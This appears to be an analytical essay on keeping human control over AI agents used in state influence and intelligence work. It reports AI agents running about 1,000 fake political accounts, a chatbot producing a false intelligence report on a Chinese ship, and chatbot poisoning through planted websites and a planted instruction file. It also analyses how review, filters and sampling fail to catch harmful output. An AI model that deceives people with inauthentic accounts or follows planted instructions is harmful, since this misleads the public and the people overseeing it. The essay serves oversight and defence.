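Eady and colleagues' study appeared more than six years after the election it covers. An agent that changes its messages every hour can't wait for such evidence, so it has to learn from reach and replies, even if everyone involved agrees that the aim is trust.

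### IntelEye's thousand accounts

In one recent case, software apparently chose political positions by itself. The New York Times' September 2026 report on Iranian and Chinese AI agents also covered IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that had used such agents to run fake accounts ahead of Israel's October election. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns* appears to carry the Times text, and places the activity in the summer. Ynet reports that American intelligence and the platforms had noticed the activity early in the year, and that former employees of the Israeli spyware maker NSO founded the company in 2023.

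Maor Sellek, a co-founder, confirmed much of the story. He said the company bought about 10,000 accounts and that agents based on the Chinese model DeepSeek operated about 1,000 of them. According to Ynet, he also said the model chose the topics and the texts without direct human involvement. Some accounts backed Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him. They commented on posts and videos and tried to start conversations with users. The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* adds that the comments were meant to boost engagement, and that Sellek said they had little success.

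Sellek denied that this was an influence campaign. "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," he told the Times, describing the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He conceded that the company should have told the platforms about it. A Meta spokesman took a harsher view and called it an apparently coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms. Both descriptions could be true, because Meta bans networks of fake accounts for their deceptive behaviour, whatever their purpose. An experiment on people who don't know they are in one would still break that rule. (The Times of Israel treats the network with the "Mother-Child" comments as the work of a different Israeli company.)

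If Sellek's account is right and the goal was engagement, posts for and against Netanyahu served it equally well. Who should govern Israel, clearly a question of political aims, then became a choice of means that the software could make either way. The company could have brought this about just by giving the agents a measure with no politics in it and letting them work in a political debate, without anyone deciding to hand the choice of aims to the software.

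But the evidence for this reading is thin. It comes from a man whose company looks better if no employee picked a side, and the agents' instructions do not appear to be public. A person who wanted to inflame the debate, or to show off the system to customers on both sides, could also have ordered posts for and against. The case shows that one operator could run about 1,000 accounts without a consistent political line, but not who or what decided that.

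### How often people would have to revisit the aim

The philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people revise their ends as they discover what the means would require them to give up. A minister may learn how much she values the residents' trust only when she sees a plan that would sacrifice it. If Dewey is right, no instruction she gives at the start can be final, and aims can be kept apart from means only if she reconsiders the aim whenever she learns something new about it from the means.

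How often that happens depends mostly on whether the system may invent methods. If it may only answer residents' questions about the forged memo, using facts that officials have checked, little can happen that the minister didn't foresee. She could review the aim after each trust survey, perhaps four times in the year before the vote, and also if the debate moves to a new subject or the survey contradicts the quick measures.

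A system that tries one new method a day would need about 365 reviews a year, and one that tries a new method every hour would need 8,760. At that rate the minister would be doing the commander's job, and doing it badly. She could let the commander review the methods, but he would then be deciding which losses of trust are acceptable, and that decision is part of the aim.

The workable compromise is to limit the system to a short list of approved methods and have a person decide on any addition. Goldfarb and Lindsay's exception for judgements that people can state in advance would cover such a system. But the system would lose much of the flexibility that makes agents attractive, especially in the last two days before the vote.

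## Whether people keep real control at machine speed

A short list of approved methods limits what a system may do, but somebody still has to decide how closely a person will watch it. An official could truthfully describe several arrangements as human oversight. In the air base case, an officer could read every reply before it appears, approve a plan and leave the replies to the software, monitor the replies as they go out and stop them if needed, or check the record the next day.

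### Four places to put a person

Suppose the embassy's agents draft 20,000 replies a day, or about one every four seconds.

| Arrangement | What the person knows before a reply goes out | What the person can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each message | The draft and the post it answers | Any harmful reply she notices |
| Approval of a plan | The aims, audiences, permitted claims and some specimen replies | The kinds of harm she foresaw |
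| Supervision with power to stop | Nothing about the particular reply | Further harm, once she notices a fault |
| Audit afterwards | Nothing about the particular reply | A repeat of the same mistake |

Approval of each message, which looks like the strictest of the four, can miss harm from the messages' combined effect because the reviewer reads them one at a time. Under the plan to answer every complaint about the fuel leak, for example, each reply could be true and polite while trust in the base fell. A reviewer could approve all 20,000 replies without learning that trust had fallen, but an auditor with a survey would find out.

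Approving a plan gives a commander less control the more the plan leaves for the agents to decide. If it contains 40 finished answers and the agents may only choose among them, he has read nearly everything that residents will read. But if the agents write freely, he has approved only a description of the messages, since they haven't been written yet.

Being able to stop the system limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. If the agents start calling residents foreign operatives and the officer takes ten minutes to notice, the agents will have sent about 140 more replies. If she is asleep for eight hours, they will have sent nearly 6,700. She can delete the replies, but residents will already have taken screenshots.

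An auditor knows more than anyone else, including how people reacted, and can trace a fault that appears in hundreds of replies. Auditing suits small, repeated mistakes, but it does nothing about a single reply that accuses the chairwoman of the residents' association on the eve of the vote.

### What it costs to read everything

Reading 20,000 drafts at 45 seconds each takes 250 hours, which would occupy about 32 people for an eight-hour shift without breaks. Writing the replies by hand would take far longer.

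If 2% of the drafts are harmful, the reviewers have 400 to find. They let 40 through if they catch 90%, and 200 if they catch half. The embassy wouldn't know the reviewers' actual catch rate unless somebody added drafts known to be harmful to the queue and counted how many the reviewers stopped.

The lower figure is quite possible, because people are bad at finding rare things. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer at the embassy would read 49 acceptable drafts for every harmful one.

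Two obvious ways to reduce the staff needed are to read a random sample of drafts or to have software pick out the risky ones. The table compares them, assuming that the software flags 80% of harmful drafts and 10% of harmless ones.

| What people read | Drafts read per day | Reviewers | Harmful replies published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, catching 90% | 20,000 | 32 | 40 |
| Everything, catching half | 20,000 | 32 | 200 |
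| A random 500, catching 90% | 500 | 1 | 391 |
| Only flagged drafts, catching 90% | 2,280 | 4 | 112 |

With these numbers, four people with a filter do better than 32 people without one only if the 32 catch fewer than 72% of the harmful drafts. The four also have an easier task, because one in seven flagged drafts is harmful, compared with one in 50 of all drafts. But the filter misses 80 harmful drafts, and these would go out even if the embassy assigned all 32 people to the flagged drafts, with almost seven minutes for each. If the filter runs on the same LLM that wrote the drafts, it may well miss the errors that the LLM tends to make.

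Random sampling stops very few harmful drafts, but it shows how common they are. A sample of 500 would put their share between about 1 and 3%. Sampling is much worse at finding rare, serious errors. If five of the day's replies wrongly accuse a named resident, the sample has only a 12% chance of including any of them. Sampling is most useful as a check on the filter. On the first day, one extra person reading 500 of the unflagged drafts would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one harmful draft that the filter missed.

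### Experiments on automation bias

All these figures depend on how readily reviewers accept what a machine shows them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) reports the largest experiment on this in a national-security setting. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wingtip and tail.

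After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, people received no advice.

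Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests a short introductory course could make reviewers worse. The finding about the most knowledgeable people is less certain, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly.

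Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Those trials seem to include many in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the team estimates that when the advice was wrong, members of the public followed it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%.

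The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it wasn't (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the public (11.7% and 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but say they can't prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the invited cadets finished the survey. The cadets did know more about AI, but knowledge of AI made no significant difference in the statistical model. Something about West Point seems to help, perhaps the training, the selection or the habit of taking such exercises seriously.

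Participants in both groups failed to adopt correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which the team calls algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the aversion, because the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, and many of them presumably kept an answer that the AI had confirmed. But rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down.

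The result is moderately encouraging for the embassy. Trained reviewers may catch more than untrained ones. But participants had everything they needed in the picture, while a reviewer who reads that the stream is now safe has to look up the water tests. A filter also encourages errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because no machine pointed it out, and the experiment couldn't measure those.

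Fluent text may be harder to resist than a label on a picture. Defense One (2026) describes research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school in which people using LLMs spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report, produced with the help of AI, circulated in the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

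An analyst at Special Operations Command, which also wants AI agents to respond to foreign audiences, had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material on board. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays CNN's account, the analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to trusting.

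Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, learned how the analyst had produced it, and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. The account rests on unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command, where the intelligence on the cargo came from, answered CNN's request for comment.

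People took every consequential step in this case. A person asked the question, a person sent out the report, and officers planned the boarding. A rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing, because people did approve. Somebody saved the situation by going back to the evidence. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that it is unclear what checks the report had passed before that, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added its own interpretation.

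The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Readers have some doubt about a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the same answer in an official template looks like the work of an analyst who has weighed the sources. In the air base case, a tool's guess that the rival runs the residents' association could reach the minister as a numbered paragraph in a briefing, and she would have no reason to ask where it came from.

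Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. This doesn't contradict the West Point results, which compare young cadets with other young people and not with older officers. The sources also described pressure to produce intelligence faster. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the journalist Katrina Manson has described the same pressure in targeting. By her account, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform, went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds, once it included LLMs. Commanders still make the final decision, but she thinks their ability to cross-check is eroding.

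The boarding party needed time to get into position, which probably gave officials a chance to reconsider. An automated reply about the fuel leak has no such delay unless someone builds one in.

### Portal Kombat and poisoned sources

An adversary could plant a mistake like the one about the ship, though no one has suggested that China or Iran planted that one. Data poisoning can work when a developer trains a model on false material, or later, when the finished model retrieves it from the web. The second way is quicker, because a page can turn up in an answer within hours of being published.

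Portal Kombat, a pro-Russian network that VIGINUM exposed in February 2024, runs hundreds of websites in dozens of languages. In *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation*, Vinci, a former CIA officer, writes that the network aims to get chatbots such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to repeat its claims to people who trust the chatbots. Vinci cites NewsGuard, a company that tracks online disinformation. NewsGuard counted more than 3.6 million stories from the network in 2024 and found in tests that chatbots regularly passed on the network's propaganda.

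Estimates differ on how often chatbots repeat the network's disinformation. Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for a 2025 study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation, while 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. NewsGuard would be expected to find a higher rate because it asks about false claims it already knows are circulating. The researchers think the main cause is a shortage of good sources on some subjects, which leaves the planted pages as the best match. If that shortage explains most cases, planting articles about an obscure air base would work better than planting them about a famous war, because 50 planted articles may be most of what a chatbot can find about the base.

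Suppose the rival publishes the forged memo on 50 websites in six languages. An analyst at the embassy asks her tool what is known about weapons at the base. It retrieves the articles and writes that many international outlets have reported nuclear storage there. She works for the side that owns the base, so she will probably notice the error. She is more likely to be fooled on matters she can't easily check. For example, the rival could plant stories that it funds the residents' association, because it would gain more from the embassy accusing honest critics than from the memo.

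*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attack can stay hidden in the LLM systems that companies use to analyse their own databases. An outsider plants false data, which has no effect until an honest employee asks an ordinary question. The systems don't check whether what they read is authentic, and when two items conflict, they may follow the wrong one because nobody has told them which takes priority. In one example, a planted file contains an instruction to multiply all revenue by 1.5, and the system reports the inflated figure.

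Government tools could inherit the problem. A former senior US official described them to CNN as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Militaries also have a reason to mix secret and public data, because the tools tend to work better with more data. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that this mixing also leaves militaries more exposed. A reader may give a claim from a planted website the same weight as an intercepted phone call when both appear in the same paragraph.

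Vinci recommends checking several sources and regularly testing each with questions whose answers are already known. Both are good advice for an analyst, but he also suggests comparing one chatbot with another, which is a weak check here. Two chatbots that search the same web will find the same 50 articles, so their agreement provides only about as much evidence as one article.

A better check is to trace each claim to its earliest appearance and count the separate origins. The 50 articles about the memo would then count as one source, an anonymous document. The tool can help by attaching a source and a date to every sentence, and by keeping public material marked as public after it is combined with secret material. For the claims that matter most, the analyst needs something the rival can't publish, such as the association's bank records or a conversation with its treasurer.

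### What the rules require

The best-known American rule on human control of military AI is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version expressly excludes cyberspace capabilities and autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover software that argues with residents about a fuel leak. That software falls instead under the approval requirements for MISO, which are older than LLMs, and the Pentagon's general principles for responsible AI.

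The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 has drawn attention mostly for its emphasis on speed. Pete Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and a memo announced that about three million military and civilian staff would get access to leading models. More than 1.3 million had used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months. It is much less clear what human judgement should consist of. A source familiar with current policy told CNN that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Officials added that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. If this is the position for air strikes, guidance on messages is unlikely to be stricter.

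Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the Pentagon also keeps promising to obey the law when it uses AI. The promise does little to limit influence work, because American law doesn't forbid fictitious accounts.

Some international texts are broader and cover military AI in general. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which isn't legally binding and which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train the people who use or approve such systems to make informed judgements and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Another is NATO's set of principles, adopted in 2021, which call for clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A commander could satisfy NATO's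 principles with any of the four arrangements, provided that somebody is responsible and the system can be switched off.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and disregard or override the output. But it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army that uses AI to answer propaganda will therefore have weaker oversight duties than a European bank that uses it to assess loans.

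### Where minutes matter

The case for taking people out of the loop depends on stories that spread fast. If a story's number of new readers per hour grows by 50% every hour, half a day is far too long to wait, but after half an hour the story is gaining readers only 22% faster than at the start. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from replacing a slow approval process with a quick one. A duty officer with authority to decide can be quick, and removing the officer as well saves only the last half-hour.

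That half-hour does matter in a few cases. If a forged notice tells residents to evacuate because fuel tanks are burning, people may be on the road within minutes. But the correction is simple, because staff at the base know whether the tanks are on fire. The commander can still make the judgement herself by approving the wording months ahead, when she has time to think about it. Software can then publish the correction once the fire station confirms that there is no fire.

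Most of the work moves far more slowly. The American network in Central Asia and the Middle East ran for almost five years, and the Iranian accounts gathered followers for months. The vote on the lease is a year away. The embassy can take days or weeks to decide whether to mention the fuel leak at all, which residents to address, and what evidence would justify accusing the rival. Handing these decisions to agents to save time would sacrifice deliberation for very little benefit.

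Human control is still hardest to keep in the last two days before the vote. Software can find a new forgery, trace its earliest copy and draft a reply in a minute or two. The duty officer can then spend her half-hour checking whether the reply is true and whom it might wrongly accuse. She can do that for a handful of stories a day but not for 20,000 replies, so the agents would have to use only the finished answers in the plan until she approves a new one. Because of that delay, some residents would read the forgery before the answer.

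Even this arrangement fails if the officer approves whatever appears on her screen. The embassy could test for this beforehand by running drills that mix in false drafts and planted sources, and counting how many she stops.
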